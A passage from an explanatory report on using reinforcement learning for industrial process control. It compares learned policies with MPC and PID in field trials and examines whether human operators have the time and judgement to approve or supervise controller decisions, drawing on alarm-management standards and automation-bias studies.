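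MPC can violate its constraints if its model is wrong. If the tank's valve passes more water than the model assumes, the level can exceed 1.10 metres even though every plan kept it below. With a complicated nonlinear model, the optimiser may also fail to find any permitted plan in time, so the plant needs a rule for that case. But with MPC, an engineer can lower the limit from 1.10 to 1.05 metres by changing one number. If the limit is part of a policy's reward, the engineer has to retrain the policy and check it again.

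Performance seems to depend most on the quality of the model. Most of the studies that Reiter and colleagues review found that MPC did better when it had a good model. Its costs were lower than reinforcement learning's by less than 4 per cent in two of them and by 16 per cent in a third. Other researchers report that reinforcement learning did better where the models were poor, though they did not test versions of MPC designed to tolerate model errors. A learned policy also performed better than MPC in real drone races.

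Tests in occupied or working buildings are rarer. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for a month in the same Indiana house with a heat pump. Reinforcement learning used 22 per cent less energy than the existing controller, and MPC 20 per cent less. However, the house was slightly less comfortable under reinforcement learning, and MPC's savings were larger once the researchers adjusted for comfort.

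Reinforcement learning was attractive in that house mainly because it needed less engineering. The MPC team built and adjusted its model by hand, while the reinforcement learning controller learned a similar model from past data. It used this model to plan ahead, much as MPC does, so the test provides little evidence about policies that map measurements directly to actions. The learned controller still needed more preparation than the team had expected, because the method they first chose did not work in the house.

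*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of managing home energy on real equipment. Simple rules, machine learning and optimisation led to equal costs. When that happens, the simplest method is usually the best choice because it is the cheapest to maintain.

### Using learning to improve a conventional controller

Several designs are meant to provide the benefits of learning without giving a neural network control of the valves. In one, the policy tunes a PID controller as conditions change. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a simulated reactor whose behaviour changed over time. A conventional PID controller failed to reach the target concentration, while the learned approach reached it quickly and accurately.

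A PID controller with fixed settings is a weak baseline for judging a learned tuner, though. Engineers have long used gain scheduling, in which they calculate separate PID settings for different operating conditions and the controller looks up the right ones. This needs no learning, and anyone can inspect the lookup table. A learned tuner should outperform gain scheduling before a plant adopts it. It also needs limits, since on the tank with the long pipe any K above 15.7 would make the level oscillate out of control. An engineer could cap K at 8, which would keep a gain margin of about 2 whatever the network proposed.

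A different design uses learning only to find a good operating point. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with delayed effects and conflicting goals. The controller adjusts three inputs, velocity, gain and shift, to bring an output to a target of 70 while limiting energy use and wear. A PID controller can reach the target with velocity alone, but gain and shift determine much of the energy use and wear.

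The team trained 50 policies with each of three algorithms. The most successful algorithm, TD3, either solved the task or failed badly, depending on the random start of its training. One failed policy drove the output to 100. The best policy set gain to its minimum and shift to its maximum, so the team fixed both inputs at those values and retuned a PID controller to handle velocity.

| Controller | Total reward (closer to zero is better) |
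|---|---|
| PID with gain and shift at neutral | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 policy | −204.92 |
| PID with the learned gain and shift | −203.46 |

The hybrid matched the best policy without the risk of a policy from a bad training run reaching the plant. Failed runs waste only computer time when an engineer can discard them.

But this result is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it appears. Both learned settings were at the ends of their ranges, so an engineer could have tried the four combinations of extreme settings, with the same search over 100 PID tunings for each. At 200 steps per trial, that would take 80,000 simulated steps, whereas the 50 TD3 runs took 1.75 million. The plain PID controller had neutral settings throughout, so its poor score was mostly due to the lack of any search. Gu and colleagues also work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing.

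Learning can also improve a written recipe. Many chemical plants make products in batches, following recipes with steps such as "feed until the mass reaches a given value, then hold the temperature". Experts choose the values from experience, and PID controllers carry out the steps. Brandner and Lucia kept the structure of such a recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor and trained a network to choose the recipe's 14 values, which include temperatures, feed rates, PID settings and the conditions for moving to the next phase.

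They compared this with direct control, in which a network sets the feed and cooling water at every step. They trained 288 direct agents with different settings and tested each on 50 batches. Only 58 completed every batch within the five-hour limit, and the best of those still broke a constraint in 1.54 per cent of the states it passed through. The three recipe-based agents, each trained with a different reward, never broke a constraint. On average, they also finished batches more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe, which was faster than the best direct agent.

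The recipe gives the agent far fewer chances to make a mistake. The direct agent's violation figures imply roughly 400 time steps per batch, and a bad action at any of them could cause trouble. The recipe-based agent makes 14 choices, and PID controllers handle everything in between. Experts can also restrict each choice to a range they consider safe.

Fifty batches without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6 per cent of batches, and everything was done in simulation. MPC with a perfect model was faster than any of the learned agents, but Brandner and Lucia chose this problem partly because real plants seldom have a model that is both that good and simple enough to optimise in time.

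The recipe also makes human approval more practical. An operator could review five values before the first phase, six before the second and three before the last, all in familiar units, whereas nobody could review 400 separate changes to the feed and cooling water this way.

Lin and colleagues instead use a conventional method, iterative learning control, to guide the policy's training. This method corrects each batch using the errors of earlier ones. In operation, a weighted combination of controllers eases the transition to a policy that works alone. Engineers who want conventional controllers to keep the loop would accept the training method but probably object to eventually giving the policy sole control.

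### The heating network at the ETA Research Factory

Tests on working industrial equipment are the best check on these arguments. The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Germany, has a heating network that supplies machines and buildings. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* analyses a trial there in which a learned policy replaced the network's rule-based supervisory controller.

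The network has a gas boiler, a heat store and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce heat and electricity. Electricity prices change during the day, so a good controller would run the units when electricity is expensive and store the surplus heat. It should also keep the supply at 70 °C during production and 55 °C when only the buildings need heat.

The policy acted every 180 seconds. It could set each heat and power unit and the boiler to off or one of two temperatures, and set the store to charge, discharge or idle, for a total of 81 combinations. An action mask, which removes forbidden choices before the policy selects one, kept each heat and power unit running for at least three hours after it started, so the policy could not switch that unit off for 60 consecutive decisions.

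The policy's choices overwrote the rule-based commands on the PLC, but the PLC still ran the pumps, valves and local temperature loops. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the PLC restored the rule-based controller. The policy resumed once the temperature was back in range.

The researchers trained the policy in a simulator and compared both controllers over 90 simulated days and three real days.

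| | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature shortfall, K | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average running time of heat and power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

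In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18 per cent and supplied slightly warmer water, although it started the heat and power units much more often. On the real network, it cost 4 per cent more than rule-based control and its temperature shortfall was three times as large, and it improved only on CO₂ emissions, which were slightly lower.

The fallback did little to prevent the shortfall, because its purpose was to keep the equipment within safe temperatures. Water a few degrees below a 70 °C target is still far above the 45 °C limit. A plant would need a second, tighter limit to protect the quality of supply.

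### Why the simulated savings disappeared

This is a clear sim-to-real gap. The researchers had calibrated the simulator with real measurements, and over a two-day check its total electricity and gas figures were within 6 and 5 per cent of the real ones. But several calibrated values were at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, which suggests that the model was missing something or that some measurements were wrong. A simulator can also have small errors in total energy but larger errors in timing, which determines whether the water is hot enough when a machine needs it.

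The policy had another weakness, already present in the simulation. It kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never ran the second heat and power unit. This steadied the temperature but made no use of changing electricity prices. The paper suggests three connected causes: the policy had no forecasts of prices or demand, the reward may have given too little weight to long-term costs, and the discount factor gave too little weight to future savings.

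With 480 decisions a day, the discount factor matters a great deal. A saving made a day later would count for less than 1 per cent of its value with γ = 0.99, but 62 per cent with γ = 0.999. A policy trained with the lower discount factor would have almost no reason to store heat for the next day.

These weaknesses explain why the policy didn't save more, but not why its savings vanished on the real network, since it had them in simulation too. The mismatch between simulator and plant is the likelier cause.

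The three-day comparison is also limited because the researchers could not start both runs with the same temperatures in the stores, although they controlled the heat demand, the electricity demand and the production mode. If a 10-cubic-metre store started one run 10 °C warmer, it would hold about 116 kilowatt-hours of extra heat. For a factory that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a day, that is nearly 4 per cent of the demand over three days, about as large as the cost difference between the controllers. Over 90 days it would be about 0.1 per cent. Expressing costs per kilowatt-hour makes runs easier to compare, but it does not completely remove the advantage of a warmer start.

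The rule-based controller's cost differed by 0.5 cents between the simulation and the real network, more than the 0.3-cent difference between the two controllers on the real network. The trial therefore gives little reason to believe that the policy is truly more expensive, though the 1.6-cent saving from the simulation did not appear. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, because the difference was large and the rule-based controller had the same shortfall in both settings.

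A companion benchmark adds stronger controllers for comparison on the same network. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Material*, published data from simulated and real experiments with reinforcement learning, MPC and market-based control. The accompanying guide, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, explains that in the market-based controller, software agents for each piece of equipment bid in a local auction. The guide describes the files but does not rank the controllers. The data include 16 months of heat demand, electricity use and prices, so other teams can test controllers under the same conditions. Such tests matter because a policy that does better than simple rules may still do worse than MPC.

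### Where conventional control had already failed

Supporters of learned control reply that these comparisons leave out the places where it has helped most. At the Yokkaichi butadiene column, conventional automation had failed and the realistic alternative was more manual work, so a learned policy didn't need to match a perfect MPC to be worth having. People still make many of the decisions above the regulatory layer in other plants too, so Yokkaichi is unlikely to be unique.

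The reply is persuasive for such tasks, but it does not show that learning was necessary. With the same 18 months and simulator of the column, engineers might have designed a better conventional controller, and nobody has reported trying. Some of the improvement may have come from studying the column closely.

Learned control has also succeeded where automation already existed. BCOOLER used less energy than hand-written rules that engineers had tuned beforehand, but the ETA policy did not improve on rules that already worked. A working conventional controller makes a large gain less likely but does not rule one out.

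### What a fair comparison needs

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite the observation that researchers tend to use the method they know and stress the weaknesses of the other. A fair test therefore needs a conventional controller that someone has seriously tried to improve. MPC should receive any price forecasts that the policy receives, and the PID controller should not be left at its neutral settings when the policy gets months of tuning.

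The controllers being compared should also deliver the same service. In the Indiana house, the ranking of the two methods reversed once the researchers accounted for comfort. At ETA, adjusting for service would have made the policy look even worse, because it cost more and also supplied cooler water.

The test has to be long enough for the difference to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose that two controllers alternate, and that the cost difference between one day and the next varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. After three pairs of days, the standard error of the average difference is

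0.8 / √3 ≈ 0.46 cents

which is larger than the 0.3 cents measured at ETA. After 30 pairs it falls to 0.15. Where a plant has large heat stores, each controller inherits the temperatures that the other one left behind, so longer turns are better than single days, and the test should correct for the heat in the stores at the start and end of each turn.

Researchers should report every training run, not only the best one. A plant that buys the method will have to train its own policy, and that policy might fail, as some TD3 runs did on the Industrial Benchmark. Researchers should also report breakdowns, whatever their cause, because the operator loses the controller either way. Mulayim and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in a commercial building in which controllers often failed because of communication errors rather than the control method.

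Finally, the comparison should include the cost of upkeep. Industrial energy systems change as equipment ages, companies add machines and suppliers alter their tariffs. After such a change, the ETA researchers may have to adjust the simulator, retrain the policy and repeat the search for good training settings. MPC also needs an updated model, and rules need new thresholds. A policy that saves 5 per cent in its first year could still cost more than a conventional controller if a specialist has to rebuild it whenever the plant buys a new boiler.

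## Does the process leave time for a person?

How much a person can usefully do depends first on how quickly the process can go wrong. Engineers can usually estimate this before training a policy, and the estimate may rule out an oversight arrangement no matter how good the policy and operator are.

### The time budget

Suppose that something fails, the policy computes the right correction, and the correction waits for an operator's approval. Approval is compatible with preventing the accident only if

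t(detect) + t(compute) + t(notice) + t(decide) + t(enter) + t(process) < process safety time

The detection delay lasts until the measurements show the problem. The policy then computes a proposal, and the operator has to notice it, decide, and enter the change. The last delay is the time the process takes to respond, including its dead time.

The time available to respond starts running at the failure, which may be long before anyone sees a sign of it. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes the accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a faulty level sensor kept a tank's high-level alarm from sounding. An independent switch that should have stopped the inflow also failed, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion.

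Akintoye and Harrow estimate the available time by dividing the distance to the limit by the speed at which the process approaches it. In the tank from the earlier sections, a surplus inflow of 0.01 cubic metres per second raises the level by 0.6 metres, from the set-point to the hazardous mark, in 120 seconds. A surplus of 0.0005 cubic metres per second takes 40 minutes. The table is based on the assumptions that the policy makes a proposal once the level has risen by 3 centimetres, that approval takes five minutes, and that a long pipe delays the change in flow by ten seconds.

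| | Surplus of 0.01 m³/s | Surplus of 0.0005 m³/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 s | 120 s |
| Computation | negligible | negligible |
| Noticing, deciding and entering | 300 s | 300 s |
| Process response | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | 316 s | 430 s |
| Process safety time | 120 s | 2,400 s |

With the larger surplus, the tank reaches the hazardous level more than three minutes before the correction takes effect. With the smaller one, the level is only 1.11 metres when the correction takes effect. On these assumptions, approval is quick enough for any surplus below about 0.0037 cubic metres per second, or 18 per cent of what the fully open valve can pass.

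A supervised closed loop has a similar time budget. The controller acts immediately, so the budget matters when the controller is wrong and the operator has to notice and take over. If the first clear sign is an alarm at 1.2 metres, the operator has 80 seconds left with the larger surplus and about 27 minutes with the smaller one.

If an interlock reliably shuts the valve before the tank overflows, neither human approval nor supervision has to be fast enough to prevent the overflow. A slow operator then causes an unnecessary shutdown, which is expensive but much less serious than an overflow.

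### How much time operators need

The best available figures come from alarm management, since answering an alarm involves much the same steps as reviewing a proposal. ISA-18.2, the American alarm management standard, defines an alarm as a signal "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management*, 2021). Sources differ on how much time is enough.

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives rules for layer-of-protection analysis, in which engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and estimate how often each would fail. To count an operator's response as a safeguard, they must show that the operator can detect the problem, decide what to do and act within a maximum allowable response time, which is usually at most half the process safety time.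 Under these rules, this maximum should exceed 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, and 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. The process safety time should therefore be more than 10 minutes in the first case and more than 20 in the second.

EEMUA's guide to alarm systems is more cautious. According to Akintoye and Harrow, its 2007 edition recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm. EEMUA has since revised the guide, most recently as *Alarm Systems* (2024). The safety consultancy exida, in *Saved by the Bell* (2009), assumes that a trained operator who is always watching the process will respond correctly 90 per cent of the time if given more than 20 minutes.

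Drills suggest that people can often act faster. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering alarms such as a low level in a steam drum. The average response took between 2.2 and 7.0 minutes, depending on the alarm, and every operator finished within the permitted 10 to 30 minutes. But each drill began when someone handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the times exclude how long it takes to notice an alarm. The operators also followed responses that the plant had defined in advance. A policy's proposal helps by already containing an action, but the operator may have no written procedure to check it against. Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for the operator when a fault is novel and needs diagnosis.

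An operator who has just enough time to respond may still fail. In the method that Bridges and colleagues use to estimate human error, an operator who has only about two-thirds of the normal time is ten times as likely to fail. They also cite older figures for nuclear control rooms, where the chance of a correct diagnosis was 90 per cent after 10 minutes and 99 per cent after 40. HSE, the British safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to act correctly in 1 in 10 emergencies, or 1 in 100 at best.

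Real processes often leave a person too little time to respond. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three failures on a column that separates xylene, a raw material for plastics. In one, a closed valve trapped vapour in the column and the pressure rose from the alarm setting of 0.9 bar towards the design limit of 5.3 bar. All three failures left far less than EEMUA's 20 minutes, and the engineers concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safeguard. Automatic protection must also act within the process safety time. Dearden points out in *Specifying SIF Response Time* that safety equipment can slow down with age, so it has to be fast enough when new to stay within that limit later.

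In this kind of analysis, Bridges and colleagues do not count an operator's alarm response as a safeguard against the same operator's mistake, because the tiredness or distraction that caused the mistake may persist. If an operator approves a bad proposal, the plant therefore needs another safeguard, even if the operator would have half an hour to correct the mistake.

### Approval as dead time

An approval that comes soon enough to prevent an accident can still make control worse. A correction has no effect until the operator approves it, so the wait w adds to the dead time θ the process already has. The control consultant McMillan calls dead time the ultimate limit on how well a control loop can perform.

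Shinskey (2013), in *Killing Model-Based Control Dead Time*, calculates the best response that any controller could achieve. Suppose a disturbance makes the tank's level rise at r metres per second. The level keeps rising until the first correction takes effect. An ideal controller then makes it fall at the same speed until it is back at the set-point, so a graph of the deviation is a triangle with height and area

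peak deviation = r · (θ + w)

accumulated deviation = r · (θ + w)²

With the surplus of 0.0005 cubic metres per second, r is 0.25 millimetres per second.

| | No approval | Five-minute approval |
|---|---|---|
| Total dead time | 10 s | 310 s |
| Peak deviation | 0.25 cm | 7.75 cm |
| Accumulated deviation | 0.025 metre-seconds | 24 metre-seconds |

The wait makes the peak 31 times as high and the accumulated deviation 961 times as large. A better policy can reduce these figures only if it receives advance information about the disturbance, such as notice of a change from the next unit's operators.

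Many processes settle at a new value by themselves, which limits the damage. For these, Shinskey's formula for the best achievable peak is

peak deviation = D · (1 − exp(−(θ + w)/τ))

where D is the deviation that would result if nobody acted and τ is the time constant. Take a heated vessel with a dead time of 1 minute and a time constant of 20 minutes, and a disturbance that would eventually warm it by 10 °C. The best possible peak is 0.5 °C without approval and 2.6 °C with a five-minute wait.

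The added dead time also forces the controller to react more gently. For a process like the tank, the tuning rule in Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, gives a controller gain of

K = 1 / (2 · k · θ)

when engineers want tight control, with k the speed at which the fully open valve raises the level (0.01 metres per second). A dead time of 10 seconds gives K = 5, the value used in the previous section. A dead time of 310 seconds gives 0.16. If someone kept K at 5 and made every move wait five minutes, the gain would be about ten times the stability limit. The level would swing more and more widely, even though the operator approved each move promptly and exactly as proposed.

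A learned policy can fail similarly if its training simulator applied every action immediately. While earlier corrections await approval, the level stays high and the policy proposes closing the valve further. Engineers should therefore include realistic approval waits in the simulator and add pending changes to the policy's state, as they would for the delay in a long pipe. The wait also makes it harder to use advisory mode as a trial period, because a policy trained with a five-minute wait would probably respond too weakly once the wait is removed.

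Operators who review proposals at set intervals add still more delay. Skogestad and Grimholt count half the interval between a digital controller's samples as dead time. By the same reasoning, someone who checks for proposals every 15 minutes adds an average of seven and a half minutes before the review starts.

### Delay when the policy runs in the cloud

Network delay also adds dead time, but usually much less than a person does. A 150-millisecond delay is one two-thousandth as long as a five-minute approval. An ordinary network delay hardly matters for the tank or for Google's cooling controller, which runs on a five-minute cycle.

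Delay matters a great deal for a robot. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (Nguyen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that need a new movement command every 10 to 20 milliseconds from a policy running in the cloud. If the round trip takes 100 milliseconds and the robot acts every 20, each command is based on the robot's state five steps earlier. Wireless links can also stall for hundreds of milliseconds or several seconds when the network is congested or the robot moves between transmitters.

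Variation in delay, called jitter, can be worse than a longer but constant delay, because engineers can allow for a constant delay in advance. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports that common industrial protocols tolerate delay better than jitter. In its measurements, the interval between messages had a standard deviation of 36.6 microseconds with a hardware PLC and 286 microseconds with PLC software on a general-purpose computer. A variation of 286 microseconds is more than a quarter of a 1-millisecond control cycle, but is irrelevant to a loop that acts once a minute.

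To work around the delay, Nguyen and colleagues have the cloud policy predict a series of movements and send them ahead to a computer near the robot. At every step, this local computer compares the robot's actual state with the predicted one. If the difference is too large, it discards the remaining movements, holds the robot still and requests a new plan from the cloud. In simulated tasks with a network delay of about 150 milliseconds, this method cut the time the robot spent waiting by more than 60 per cent compared with requesting each movement separately.

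Holding still is a reasonable response for many robot arms, but not for every process. If the tank's connection fails while the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.01 cubic metres per second, and the valve stays in its last position, the level will reach the hazardous mark within two minutes. *Cloud-Fog Automation* (2025) describes model predictive controllers that anticipate communication delays, but this does not help when no message arrives. A local controller has to detect the lost connection and take over within the process safety time.

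The simplest solution is to keep the cloud out of the control loop. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric* (Gu, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Liveline Technologies runs in several factories. Computers on site read the PLCs' measurements, calculate new set-points and write them back, while the interlocks stay in the PLCs. The cloud receives a copy of the data for analysis. If the outside connection fails, local control continues and the copy catches up later.

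Gu and colleagues designed the full loop to take one to two seconds and never to act on data more than about two seconds old. These are design targets, and the paper does not give a measured distribution of the loop's delays. An age limit on data is useful for slow processes too, because old readings can be far off. With the tank's larger surplus, a two-second-old reading is wrong by 1 centimetre and a minute-old reading by 30 centimetres.

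### Reviews in an eight-hour shift

A process can leave time for each decision and still produce too many decisions for one person. The share of a shift that reviews take up is

share = number of units · minutes per review / minutes between decisions

If each review takes two minutes, an operator spends 13 per cent of an eight-hour shift on a single unit that needs a decision every 15 minutes, 40 per cent if it needs one every 5 minutes, and 67 per cent if it needs one every 3 minutes. An operator who looks after three units that each need a decision every 15 minutes also spends 40 per cent of the shift on reviews.

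Two minutes may be optimistic. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's guide, sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console. The target is based on an estimate that an operator needs around ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. If reviewing a proposal took as much attention, an operator who received one proposal every ten minutes would have no time for alarms.

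Operators can keep up with more proposals if each needs only a quick, simple response. In an experiment on pipeline control rooms, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* found that performance at 20 alarms in ten minutes differed significantly from performance at lower rates, and recommended at most one alarm a minute. An operator could probably click "accept" once a minute, but could hardly investigate each proposal at that rate.

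An operator's average workload over a shift can also look acceptable even if the busiest periods leave too little time for review. When a pump fails, alarms become more frequent and the policy is likely to propose larger changes, so reviews take longest when the process leaves the least time for them. If the policy makes a proposal every three minutes, an operator who spends ten minutes on an alarm misses three proposals, and newer ones have already replaced the first two. The plant then runs on old settings during the disturbance.

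Removing the reviews may not solve the workload problem, because operators can also have too little to do. HSE's *Human factors* guidance warns that this can lead to boredom, reduced alertness and a loss of awareness of what the process is doing. An operator who reviewed 96 proposals a shift and now reviews none may therefore take longer to notice when the controller goes wrong, leaving less time to take over.

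### Three reasons for speed

Engineers may want a controller to act without waiting for a person to prevent harm, protect product quality or save money. Alarm classes reflect a similar distinction. In an example from HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, alarms about equipment and product quality are usually general alarms, while those that guard against major accidents need additional documentation, training and testing.

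Preventing harm is the strongest reason for fast automatic action, but it seldom requires a learned policy, because interlocks and PID loops are also fast. The case for an unattended learned controller is stronger when no single action makes the process safe. An unstable plasma, for example, needs constant correction, though a conventional controller may be able to provide that too.

Product quality is more often a reason to use a supervised closed loop. Suppose the product in the heated vessel spoils if its temperature is off by more than 1 °C. The smallest possible peak error was 0.5 °C without approval and 2.6 °C with it, so waiting for a person would spoil the product without endangering anyone. The controller should make the corrections itself. If it goes wrong and the operator takes ten minutes to notice, the plant may lose a batch. That risk justifies good alarms and sensible limits,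 but not requiring approval for every move.

The financial case for fast autonomous action depends on how long each opportunity lasts. A five-minute wait for a person loses 8 per cent of the saving from an hour of cheap electricity, but a third of the saving from a 15-minute opportunity. Shinskey treats accumulated deviation as a measure of wasted energy or of product that is better than the customer paid for, so a long wait can be expensive. But a tank level that is 8 centimetres too high for a few minutes may cost nothing.

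Reviews also cost money. If an operator's time costs 60 euros an hour, a two-minute review costs 2 euros, so a plant loses money by reviewing changes worth 50 cents each. This favours advisory mode for a few valuable decisions and supervised autonomy for many small ones. The cost of reviews is a poor reason to leave a slow process unattended, because one operator can watch thousands of small moves at little extra cost. At Yokkaichi, a person had time to approve each change, and did so for six months. The reasons for letting the controller act there are steadier operation and savings in steam and labour, all of which are compatible with keeping an operator who can switch it off.

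## Can operators judge what the controller proposes?

Giving operators half an hour to review a proposal helps little if they cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. Operators learn to judge control moves largely by making them and seeing what happens, so their judgement may get worse as the controller takes over more of the work.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Most of these tasks are rare and difficult, and operators no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice.

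Manual skill fades without use. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may have lost that skill. Such an operator might overcorrect the level in the tank from the earlier sections, and then be unable to tell whether a fault or the corrections are making it swing.

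Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller doesn't get that preparation.

Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose the tank springs a leak while the next unit draws 0.009 cubic metres per second. By the time the leak reaches 0.008, the controller has opened the valve from 45 to 85 per cent, and the level is still 1.0 metre. The level starts to fall only when the leak exceeds 0.011 and the valve is fully open. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements. In this example, an alarm on the valve position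 would sound long before the level fell.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking the automation's decisions is "an impossible task" for a person. A company installs automation because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, then asks a person to check its decisions. That person cannot retrace the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve a decision if it was not good enough to make it.

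That conclusion seems too strong for some of the decisions operators review. An operator who knows that a fan belt has broken, or that a gauge reads too high, can reject a proposal without being better at optimisation than the policy. Operators can often judge whether the measurements are right, whether a move goes in a sensible direction and whether something unusual is happening in the plant, but they have little chance of judging whether a valve position of 39 per cent is better than 41.

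### Lapses of attention, automation bias and alarm floods

Even a capable reviewer may lose concentration. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and can presumably click "accept" the same way.

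*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students on a simulated flight task for automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's advice unchecked. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. All of them had instruments that showed the event. The students were not professional pilots, but the result suggests that a usually reliable aid can make people worse at noticing what it misses.

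Operators can also rely too little on a computer. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Reviewing proposals is hardest when many alarms sound at once. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and staff's attempts to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The regulator's full investigation report records 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body,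 draws the lesson that plants should limit alarms to a number the operator can effectively monitor.

A learned adviser would probably have struggled at Milford Haven too, because it would have received the same false valve reading and operators would have had no time to read its proposals. An adviser could help in a flood of alarms if it diagnosed the underlying fault, but operators would have only seconds to decide whether to believe the diagnosis.

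### Experiments in a simulated control room

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested advice based partly on deep reinforcement learning. In the study, 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Of these volunteers, 23 worked with on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also had an AI adviser.

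The adviser combined a learned policy with a probabilistic model that the researchers built from the plant's physical equations. The model identified the likely fault and recommended a range for each setting, and the policy then picked a value. If nitrogen was flowing too slowly into a tank, for instance, the model recommended 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the policy suggested 5.6. The screen showed the policy's value only if it fell within the model's range. Otherwise participants saw just the range, so they would not see a badly wrong value from the policy unless the model was wrong as well.

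Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, the tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to limit the pressure drop until a slow backup started. The third was a cooling fault that the participant could not fix from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator worked on it. The table gives the average time to the first control action and to the correct setting.

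| Fault | First action, without AI | First action, with AI | Correct setting, without AI | Correct setting, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Reactor cooling | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The adviser clearly made people faster when the nitrogen supply failed. During the pressure fault, it clearly shortened only the time to the first action. The differences during the cooling fault could be due to chance.

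Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced workload, but the evidence is mixed. Participants with the adviser reported less frustration and had a somewhat lower heart rate. However, the groups did not differ significantly in mental demand, effort or overall score on a standard workload questionnaire.

The adviser seems to have reduced participants' awareness of the plant. When the researchers asked questions during the faults, the group with the adviser scored lower on monitoring and intervention. Participants also rated their own awareness after each fault, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. If the live questions are the better measure, people with the adviser understood less of what was happening and did not realise it.

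*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) examines the same experiments in more detail. Eye-tracking showed that people with the adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures, and they opened fewer of the detailed plant displays. The paper's abstract reports increased situational awareness, but its results show lower scores on both awareness measures.

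In the cooling fault, which set off many alarms at once, the group with the adviser was less accurate and reported a higher workload than in the nitrogen fault. The policy kept changing its suggested value, often abruptly, to control the reactor temperature, and participants had trouble following it while also handling alarms. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the system act by itself in such cases or having people handle them manually.

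This result fits Bainbridge's view that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Designers could train the policy with a penalty for frequent changes, or show only the permitted range during a flood. Bainbridge also cites cockpit studies in which an autopilot improved control when the pilot's workload was high. Unlike an autopilot, which takes over some of the work, an advisory controller gives an already busy operator another number to read and enter.

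The students rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average, so working operators might behave differently. A more important limitation is that the researchers treated the policy's suggestions as optimal. The experiments therefore measured how well people use good advice and did not test whether they reject bad advice, which the case for human approval depends on.

### What an explanation can show

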